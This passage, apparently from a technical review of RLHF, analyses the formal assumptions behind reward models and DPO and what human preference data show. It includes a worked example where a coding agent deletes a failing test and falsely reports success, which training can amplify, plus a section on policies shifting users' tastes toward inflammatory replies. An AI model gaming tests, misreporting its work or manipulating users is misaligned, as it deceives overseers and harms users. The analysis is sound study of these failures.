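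The number of comparisons XPO needs is proportional to C · log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the size of the policy class and C measures coverage under the best possible sampling distribution instead of under π_ref. In the two-response problem, C is at most 2 because sampling each response half the time covers both. The bound therefore has no factor of exp(1/β), although it still depends exponentially on the reward range. The theorem assumes that Π contains π*, that log-ratios are bounded, and that the program finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss. Xie and colleagues expect this minimisation to become harder as β shrinks, so some of the difficulty has moved from labelling to computation. In a small experiment, XPO matched other DPO variants with significantly fewer preference labels.

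Xiong and colleagues also have an online result that needs no coverage assumption. One policy is the best given the data so far, while a second chooses responses whose reward is most uncertain relative to the first, without straying further from it than the expected information justifies. For linear rewards, this takes about d²/ε² comparisons, times a factor for the reward range. With d = 4,096 features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² alone is 1.7 billion, whereas OpenAI trained its InstructGPT reward model on 33,000 prompts. Worst-case bounds like this can be far above what a typical problem requires, but even this bound depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are linear.

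### Logarithmic regret and the base model

Several later papers measure regret, the sum of the gaps J(π*) − J(π_t) over T rounds of learning. Standard bandit algorithms without a KL penalty have a worst-case regret of order √T. *Near-Optimal Regret* proves a bound of order (K/β) · log²T for K unrelated responses, with a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward. With around 10⁹⁴ possible sentences, the factor of K makes this bound too large to be useful, so useful bounds for language models require the assumption that the rewards of different responses are related.

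*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that sampling from the optimal policy for the current reward estimate, without the bonus, still gives regret of order log T online. Offline, the greedy approach needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε if the data cover a single good policy. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves a polylogarithmic regret bound for bandits with numerical rewards that does not explicitly depend on the eluder dimension. The eluder dimension, which appears in many earlier bounds, measures roughly how often a learner that has fitted all the previous responses can still be wrong about a new one.

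These results seem to contradict Xie and colleagues, since online DPO is also greedy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient* attributes its result to the KL penalty, which bounds the ratio of every candidate optimal policy to π_ref. For rewards between 0 and 1, the closed-form optimum limits this ratio to exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. A bound that fixes β and lets T grow can include this factor in its constant. Xie and colleagues consider a small β and a limited number of rounds, where that constant dominates the bound. The penalty can therefore replace deliberate exploration only if β is not too small relative to the rewards.

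With offline data, the amount of feedback needed unavoidably depends on the base model's coverage. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves its lower bound using problems with S prompts, 2A + 1 responses and coverage coefficient C, in which only one sample in S · C · A gives information about a given pair of responses. With 100 prompts, 7 responses (A = 3) and C = 50, that is one in 15,000. The construction allows C to be as large as ½ · exp(1/(2β)), so a weaker KL penalty (smaller β) allows harder problems.

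### Reward models and DPO compared

Xiong and colleagues argue that training a separate reward model has a theoretical advantage, because the number of comparisons needed depends on the complexity of the reward and not on that of the language model. For example, judging whether a text is polite is simpler than writing it, and even a small network can do it well. In their analysis, however, the policy class consists of exactly the optimal policies for the candidate rewards, so it is no larger than the reward class. Xie and colleagues likewise note that assuming the policy class Π contains the optimal policy π* amounts to assuming that the reward is realisable. A separate reward model has the advantage only if the network trained by DPO can represent many policies that aren't optimal for any plausible reward.

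Zhao and colleagues give another reason to prefer a reward model. A laboratory can clip the reward model's scores to a fixed range, which limits how far the optimal policy can raise any response's probability above its value under π_ref. DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), has no such limit. DPO's loss contains only the responses in the dataset, so it does not directly stop the network from making some other response a million times as probable. Both arguments concern learning from a fixed dataset, and neither rules out a DPO variant that collects new comparisons, as XPO does, or changes the penalty, as the χ² method does.

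Both approaches have a problem if realisability fails. If the best reward in the class still differs from the true one by Δ, the small-error approximation implies that the gap stays near Var(Δ)/(2β) however many comparisons people provide. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies this case for the KL-regularised objective, including multi-step problems.

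## What the reward model assumes, examined formally

Even the work on misspecification assumes that a true reward exists and that only the class of reward models is at fault. The oracular reward that Chaudhari and colleagues describe has to exist, but nobody has to be able to compute or learn it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP with the reward missing, so we have to infer it from data about human behaviour.

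### The reward hypothesis

Chaudhari and colleagues rest the existence of this reward on the reward hypothesis. This is Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the claim holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over outcomes. A policy in RLHF is such a lottery, since it gives each response with some probability. Their starting point is four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

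- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, likes P at least as much as R.
- Independence: mixing P and Q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if Q lies between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

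Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. These axioms are enough for a reward to represent the preferences if the reward can depend on the whole history so far, because each step's reward can then be the change in utility it causes. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a fifth axiom about how preferences between two histories change when the same step is added to the start of both.

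*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can express. RLHF avoids most of this problem within a response, because the state contains all the text so far, but it remains across prompts, because r(x, y) scores the response to each prompt separately. For example, a laboratory might accept a model that always uses metric units or one that always uses imperial units, but not one that switches between prompts. Any reward that makes both consistent policies optimal also makes the inconsistent ones optimal.

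Constraints are harder to accommodate. Suppose a laboratory wants the most helpful model that gives harmful answers at most 1% of the time. It would reject a model that gives them 2% of the time in favour of a less helpful one that never gives them. Now suppose each model is mixed half and half with the harmless one. The harmless model is unchanged, but the other mixture gives harmful answers 1% of the time, which is allowed, and is more helpful. The laboratory's preference therefore reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes more generally that one number can represent several objectives, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

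A preference for variety also violates independence. Someone who values variety prefers a model that gives each of two equally good answers half the time over a model that always gives the same one. No score for single responses can represent this preference, but the KL penalty can, because it depends on the whole distribution of responses.

Completeness is also open to doubt. A labeller may have no view on whether a candid answer or a comforting one is better, which is different from finding them equally good. If the labeller has to pick one, the data may look the same in both cases.

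Another objection is that people are often irrational. Bowling and colleagues reply that someone's goals can be rational even if their behaviour isn't. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it is less helpful for RLHF, which infers the goals from the behaviour. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that preferences are themselves a language for describing goals. RLHF converts preferences into a reward, so it matters what information the conversion loses.

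### From noisy judgements to the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a labeller perceives each response's reward plus some random noise, r(y) + ε, and picks the response with the larger total. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the noise is independent for each response and has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). With d = r(y₁) − r(y₂), the labeller picks y₁ when ε₂ < ε₁ + d. The probability of this is

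∫ e^(−z) · exp(−e^(−z)) · exp(−e^(−z−d)) dz

The first two factors are the density of ε₁ at z, and the third is the probability that ε₂ is small enough. Substituting t = e^(−z) gives

∫₀^∞ exp( −t · (1 + e^(−d)) ) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Normally distributed noise leads to a similar curve, known as the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

Training chooses the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising

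L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

If labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with frequency p, and no other data affect the two scores, the loss is lowest when y₁'s score minus y₂'s score equals log(p/(1 − p)). This difference is 0.85 for a 70% preference and 2.20 for a 90% preference.

With more than two responses, the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds multiply to (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, so A must beat C 84% of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the single-reward assumption a strong restriction on preferences. For nine responses, the most that OpenAI's labellers ranked at once, eight independent reward gaps must determine all 36 pairwise probabilities.

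### What comparisons identify

As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, comparisons identify only differences in reward, so the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect π*, but a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. That could mislead a laboratory that discarded every answer below a fixed score. The comparisons must also link the responses. If labellers compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, the labels don't show whether A is better than C.

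The scale of the reward comes from the assumed noise. If the labellers' noise is s times as large as the model assumes, they choose y₁ with probability σ(d/s), and the fitted reward is r/s. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y ∣ x) · exp( r(x, y)/(s·β) )

so noisier labels have the same effect as a larger β. For example, a true gap of 1 produces a 73% preference at s = 1 and a 62% preference at s = 2. At β = 0.1, the better response's odds then rise by a factor of about 150 instead of 22,000.

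A laboratory can compensate by tuning β if the noise is the same everywhere. But suppose s is 2 for jokes and 0.5 for arithmetic. Then β = 0.1 acts like 0.2 on jokes and 0.05 on arithmetic, and no single β gives both the same penalty relative to the true reward.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No scores can reproduce this, because r(A) would have to be greater than itself. To find what the fit does instead, set the derivative of the loss to zero for each response a:

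Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The sums run over the other responses, and p(a, b) is how often labellers prefer a to b. The condition requires each response's predicted number of wins to equal its actual number. In the cycle, each response wins 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 of its two comparisons on average, as equal scores would predict. The best fit therefore gives all three the same reward, so π* equals π_ref at every β.

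More labels do not reduce the loss, which stays at log 2 ≈ 0.693 per comparison, the same as for assigning each answer a probability of 1/2. A model that represented the three preferences correctly would reach 0.611.

This result assumes that labellers see each pair equally often. If the pairs come from the toy problem's reference policy, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two thirds of the comparisons between different responses are between A and B. The fitted rewards for A, B and C are then about 0, −0.58 and 0.08. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.1%, down from 30%, although people's preferences haven't changed.

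*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that pooled preferences can cycle even if each person's preferences are transitive. For example, three equal groups might rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges that models like Bradley–Terry simplify derivations, but considers the transitivity they impose a decisive disadvantage.

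*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops the reward. It uses a preference model P(y ≻ y′ ∣ x), which takes in both responses and predicts how often a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. It then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

max_π min_π′ P( π ≻ π′ )

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, even when preferences cycle. In the example, it gives each response a third of the probability. The reference policy is easier to beat, since always answering C wins against it 56% of the time.

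A KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. In the example, with β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.58, 0.17 and 0.25. C gains because it beats A, the most common response. The computation is harder, however, because changing the policy also changes its strongest opponent. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) treats the problem as a matrix game and develops an algorithm for it.

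### Groups that the reward model cannot distinguish

Suppose everyone picks their favourite of two responses without any noise, but people differ in what they like and how much:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0 | A |
| 40% of people | 0 | 10 | B |
| Average | 0.6 | 4.0 | A, by 60% to 40% |

The fitted reward is higher for A by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, training with β = 0.1 raises A's share to 98%, and average utility falls from 2.3 to about 0.66.

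Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This harms students who need the money far more than it benefits the others.

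They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. As in the cycle example, the fit matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any scores.

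One known peculiarity of Borda count, an old voting rule, is that the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the labellers saw. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A-B-C and the other 40% rank them B-C-A. A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons on average and B wins 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. B therefore comes first, although 60% of people prefer A to B and nobody prefers C to B. Without C, A would come first.

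The majority in this example could put A first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's total to 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that such a reward model can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests against each other.

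It is debatable whether average utility would be a better rule. It helps the low-income students, but it also caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues think could be quite dangerous. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), economists disagree about whether preferences can be aggregated at all.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. In the table, if the 40% liked B by 1 point instead of 10, every label would stay the same, but A would have the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4.

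Noise in people's choices can help here. If each person chose according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, the first group would pick A only 73% of the time, while the second would almost never pick it. B would win 56% of comparisons overall, and the fitted reward model would rank it first. A reward model can learn how strongly people feel only from how consistently they choose, so it can't learn this from people who always pick their favourite.

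Nash learning doesn't solve this problem. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, so the unpenalised equilibrium always gives A. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the predicted probability of preferring a to b is

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

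where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s signals that people, or labelling instructions, disagree about a response.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A distributional model that ranked answers by the first percentile of their scores did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Without the first-percentile ranking, the same distributional model preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts. The improvement therefore came from penalising disagreement, which works better for safety than for the students who need information about grants.

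### Preferences that always go the same way

If every labeller prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss for that pair, −log σ(d), keeps falling as the reward gap d grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that π*(y₂) then goes to zero for any β.

This may be acceptable if y₂ is a dangerous mistake. But everyone may also prefer a response with one fewer typing error, and the model represents their agreement as an enormous difference in quality. Small samples make the problem more common. If people prefer y₁ 80% of the time, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous.

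Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected by this than DPO because its reward model is regularised and usually underfits, which keeps the scores finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

They trace the problem to how the objective values a win. With Ψ for an increasing function, they write a general objective

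E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

in which y comes from the policy in training and y′ from the policy μ that supplied the comparisons. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. This function becomes very steep near 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so it maximises the probability of winning itself. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its optimum, which is proportional to

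π_ref(y) · exp( p(y ≻ μ)/β )

Here p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y beats a response from μ. It lies between 0 and 1, so even a unanimous preference cannot cancel the penalty. The loss for learning from a fixed dataset is

L_IPO = E[ ( log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2β) )² ]

DPO's loss always falls as the difference between the two log-ratios grows. IPO's loss instead sets a target for that difference of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. For a single pair with a unanimous preference, reaching this target multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 150.

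*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model with zero IPO loss can still give the rejected response more probability than the preferred one. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 400 times as likely, it is still about 2.7 times as likely after training to zero loss with β = 0.1. This happens because the KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to the reference policy, but it may surprise a laboratory that expects training to put responses in the preferred order.

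*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that the optimum also depends on the sampling policy μ. In the cycle, IPO stays at the reference policy if μ is uniform but favours C if μ is the reference policy. One option is to sample the opposing responses from the current policy. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this online form of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for Nash learning.

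### Whether a correct ranking is enough

A defender of the Bradley–Terry model could accept that the fitted gaps are often wrong but argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one. The distribution must meet a mild condition, but it can be normal or uniform instead of Gumbel. The hidden groups fall outside the theorem because their opinions of B vary much more than their opinions of A.

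If a laboratory samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the reward model only needs to rank them correctly. The KL-regularised optimum also depends on the gaps between rewards. If the toy problem's rewards were 0, 1 and 1.1 instead of 0, 1 and 3, the ranking would be the same, but C's optimal probability at β = 1 would fall from 0.59 to 0.18. The gaps also matter because the same network weights serve every prompt, so an update may improve some answers and make others worse.

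The sizes of the reward gaps matter less as β approaches zero, since the optimal policy then puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest reward. But the reward model must then rank the best response above every other response the policy could give, including many that no labeller has seen. The defence therefore works well when the reward scale is unknown or the noise distribution is wrong, and particularly when the gaps are overstated. It doesn't help when preferences form cycles, because there is no correct ranking to learn.

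### Summed reward or regret

Further assumptions come in when people judge trajectories. Christiano and colleagues modelled the choice between two clips of behaviour as depending on the sum of the rewards in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge how good the decisions were, by comparing them with the best available. In an environment without chance, with V*(s) for the highest return attainable from state s, the regret of a clip is

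regret = V*(start) − ( sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end) )

and the probability of preferring the first clip is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose two clips show a coding agent starting from the same state. In one, it applies a quick patch that earns 2 points but leaves the program impossible to improve. In the other, it writes a test that earns nothing yet but leads to a proper fix worth 5 points. The summed-reward model predicts that people prefer the patch 88% of the time. The patch has a regret of 5 − 2 = 3 and the test has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the test 95% of the time. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows a similar disagreement, in which the clip with the larger sum of rewards is not the one with optimal decisions.

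The 2022 paper proves that unlimited preferences generated by the regret model identify the set of optimal policies, whereas preferences generated by the summed-reward model may not. For example, if all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison. But when full episodes vary in length, the constant can change which policy is optimal, because a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

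The proof assumes, for each model, that preferences fit it perfectly, so it does not establish which model people follow. The regret model is also harder to fit, because V* depends on the reward being learned. It assumes, too, that the evaluator knows which available decision was best.

In ordinary RLHF, comparing two responses by regret is equivalent to comparing them by total reward, because complete responses to the same prompt have the same V*(start), and V*(end) is zero when nothing follows. The two comparisons can differ when people judge unfinished work, or one turn of a conversation that will continue, because a question that receives little reward now may lead to a much better answer later. The token log-ratios in DPO already include the change in future value, so applying DPO's loss to unfinished segments amounts to fitting a regret model that includes the KL penalty.

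### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may read an agent's report without seeing what the agent did. Suppose the agent can fix a bug (true reward 3), delete the failing test (−3), or admit that it could not find the problem (1). If it takes either of the first two actions, it reports that all tests pass. The evaluator believes that 90% of such reports follow a real fix, so under this belief the expected reward of a passing report is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4.

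If evaluators choose according to these expectations, the reward model learns a gap of 1.4 between a passing report and an admission of failure. It gives the fix and the deletion the same score, and no number of comparisons between reports alone can separate them. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference policy's ratio of fixes to deletions.

On a typical bug, the reference policy fixes the problem 9% of the time, deletes the test 1% of the time and admits failure 90% of the time. Training with β = 0.1 works well here. Nearly every report becomes a passing one, 90% of the passing reports are honest, and the average true reward rises from 1.14 to 2.4. On a hard bug, the reference policy might fix the problem 0.1% of the time and delete the test 5% of the time. Training again makes nearly every report a passing one, but 98% of the passing reports now follow a deletion, and the average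 true reward falls from 0.80 to about −2.9. Training lowers the true reward on hard bugs because the evaluator's belief, which is right for typical bugs, is wrong for them.

The obvious remedy is to show evaluators the changed files as well as the report. Distributional rewards are less useful here, because evaluators who share a false belief do not disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' hidden context covers the reverse case, where evaluators have information that the reward model lacks. A laboratory can fix that by giving the reward model more inputs, but here the evaluators lack the information.

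### Preferences that the policy can change

A fixed reward also assumes that talking to the model does not change what people want. Suppose a user initially gives a measured reply 2 points and an inflammatory one 1 point. After reading one inflammatory reply, the user's tastes change, and from then on the scores are 1 and 4. The value of a two-turn conversation depends on whose tastes count:

| Standard | Two measured replies | Two inflammatory replies |
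|---|---|---|
| Tastes before the conversation | 4 | 2 |
| Tastes at the start of each turn | 4 | 5 |
| Tastes after the conversation | 4 | 8 |

An agent that maximised the sum of turn-by-turn scores would change the user's tastes. A bandit that treats each turn separately, and scores each reply by the tastes the user had before it, would not, because the measured reply scores higher on the first turn and the bandit gets no credit for later turns. Ignoring the future is an advantage of the bandit formulation in this case.

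The advantage depends on when the feedback arrives. If the user rates a reply after it has changed their tastes, the inflammatory reply scores 4 and the measured one 2, so even a one-step learner prefers the inflammatory reply. Hired labellers who compare two answers to a stranger's question are unlikely to have their tastes changed much. Ratings from a model's daily users carry more risk, especially if the laboratory keeps retraining on those ratings.

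Always scoring responses by people's earlier preferences would remove the incentive to manipulate those preferences, but the model would also get no credit for changing someone's mind with good evidence. Telling these cases apart requires judging which changes are legitimate, and this cannot be determined from comparisons between responses.

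## What human preference data show about those assumptions

The Bradley–Terry model treats people's choices as noisy readings of one shared reward. A simple first check is to give two people the same comparisons and see how often they choose the same response, relative to the 50% expected if they chose at random.

### How often people agree

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73%. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data. A separate group, hired without a screening test, reached 77.3%. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers' own choices matched the labellers'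 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

Later datasets cover a wider range of tasks. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels for each pair of responses to an instruction and measured how well each person's label matched the others'. *RMB* (2024) had students judge pairs for helpfulness or harmlessness and gave them a list of key points for each prompt. *TaP* (2025) had annotators compare responses to 300 prompts and allowed ties. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recruited 50 people online to judge pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and compared their choices with the existing labels.

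| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | labellers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | training labellers; unscreened labellers | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| *HREF* | each person with the others | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | students, on helpfulness; on harmlessness | 70%; 86% |
| *TaP* | annotators with each other | nearly 80% |
| Wu | new participants with existing labels | 56.1% |

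The figures in the table are typically around three in four, but they vary. The studies chose pairs, screened people and handled ties differently, so the table does not show a trend over time.

Agreement also varies a lot within studies. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when a model wrote one and a person wrote the other. In *HREF*, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. The Bradley–Terry model predicts variation like this, because people should disagree more when the rewards are closer. But the summarisation project also found that some labellers were more proficient than others, whereas the usual model assumes they are all equally noisy.

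Some disagreement comes from oversights. When the summarisation researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that they had often missed something or read the task differently, although people may also defer to each other in discussion. Other disagreement seems more persistent. Wu cites the 2025 paper *Diverging Preferences* as finding that preferences diverge for systematic reasons, rather than through random noise, in over 30% of examples.

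### What agreement of three in four can mean

An agreement rate says little about why people disagree. At least three quite different populations would agree 73% of the time:

- Everyone shares one reward but makes mistakes, and picks the better response 84% of the time on every pair. Two people then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but tastes differ. On every pair, 84% of people always choose one response and 16% always choose the other.
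- People are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which gives 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

Asking the same people again would distinguish mistakes from fixed tastes. People who make fresh mistakes each time would repeat their choice on only 73% of pairs, while people with fixed tastes would always repeat it.

Collecting many labels for each pair would reveal a mixture of unanimous and evenly split pairs, but it would not show whether an 84–16 split came from mistakes or differences in taste. To distinguish the two without asking anyone the same question twice, a laboratory has to record who gave each label. If 16% of people dislike caveats, the same people will keep choosing the answer without them. A careless labeller will also often be in the minority, but won't consistently favour one kind of answer.

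In the summarisation project, replacing a single label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would not have helped if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, because the majority of three random choices is also random. If labellers and researchers each picked the more popular summary 83% of the time on every pair, they would agree 72% of the time, and voting would raise this to 78%. The data are therefore close to what independent mistakes would produce, but fixed tastes would produce the same figures if researchers and labellers had the same mix of tastes.

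Most preference data cannot be used to measure disagreement between annotators. The summarisation project usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. To measure disagreement, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of one dataset because most of the pairs had only one annotator each.

The causes of disagreement also affect how we should judge a reward model. Lambert and Calandra reported in 2023 that reward models usually reached at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out human choices. This is similar to the rate at which two people agree, but a model can be more accurate than that rate. If two people agree 73% of the time, a model that always predicted the more popular response would be right between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs.

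### The same person asked again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices between answers that draw on what a model remembers about its user. Participants compared two answers side by side on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

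This is no higher than the agreement between different people in most of the studies above, which suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. But the tasks differ, so this is weak evidence. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance.

Because of the inconsistency, the study tested reward models only on pairs with a "much better" label. That gives a cleaner test, but it probably makes reward models look better than they would on ordinary pairs. For training, by contrast, the summarisation project found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that leaving them out made the reward model less accurate.

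Wu tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Each participant chose between two responses in 20 comparisons, and the next page sometimes asked for a reason. In four of the 20, this page presented the rejected response as the participant's choice. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant chose an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the swapped-in response, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

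Wu concludes that the signal in RLHF is partly constructed while people are being questioned. The 91% result is less direct evidence for this than it appears. Participants made their choices before the swap, so the swap would not have changed the stored labels. A person can also choose consistently and still forget the choice a moment later. Some participants probably noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation by the end. The result is stronger evidence against relying on people's written reasons for their choices than against relying on the choices themselves.

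### Cycles, length and format

Intransitive preferences are a more basic problem for a scalar reward than noise is, but agreement rates do not measure them. A preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, needs at least three responses to one prompt, but *HREF*, *TaP* and Wu asked people about pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank responses, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle even if the labeller's pairwise choices would have.

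Counting cycles would not be enough either, because noise can create them. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they must then prefer A to C about 84% of the time, but one independent label for each pair will still form a cycle about 15% of the time. If the responses are equally good, this rises to 25%. A convincing test would need many labels for each of the three pairs, to check whether the majority preferences form a cycle. The studies described here don't report how often this happens, so they neither support nor weaken the theoretical objection.

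A preference for long answers is also hard to measure, because longer answers often contain more information. Wu trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's human labels and found a correlation of 0.16 between response length and score. Length therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and even some of that may reflect real quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites stronger claims from earlier work. In some of these studies, people approved flawed answers that were verbose or assertive. In another, training with a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, led to longer answers of lower quality.

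To isolate the effect of length, a study would have to vary the number of words while keeping the content fixed. The same would work for headings and bullet points. Without such studies, we can say that people sometimes reward length when they shouldn't, but not how much an extra hundred words affects their preferences. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred copied summaries, which is a clearer case of a shortcut because the researchers knew what the labellers were supposed to be judging.

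### Models that stand in for people

Laboratories increasingly use language models as judges, and these judges often agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *TaP*, agreement between people and models peaked at 90.33%, compared with nearly 80% between people. In *HREF*, agreement was 67.4% for a method using GPT-4 Turbo and 67.0% for people.

This doesn't mean that the models understand people's preferences better than people do. If two people agree 80% of the time and every pair of responses is equally hard, each person picks the more popular response 89% of the time. A judge that always picked the popular response would therefore agree with a random person 89% of the time, but its labels would omit the 11% of choices that go the other way. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those labels would learn larger reward gaps than one trained on people's own choices.

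Model judges also make mistakes of their own. Wu tested fifteen of them, and nine almost always objected when told that they had chosen the response they had rejected. But among the thirteen tested without a coding error, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time when the experimenter simply urged it to reconsider. Agreement among models, which exceeded 90% in *TaP*, is therefore poor evidence that a preference is stable or that people share it.

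### Summed reward and regret in a delivery game

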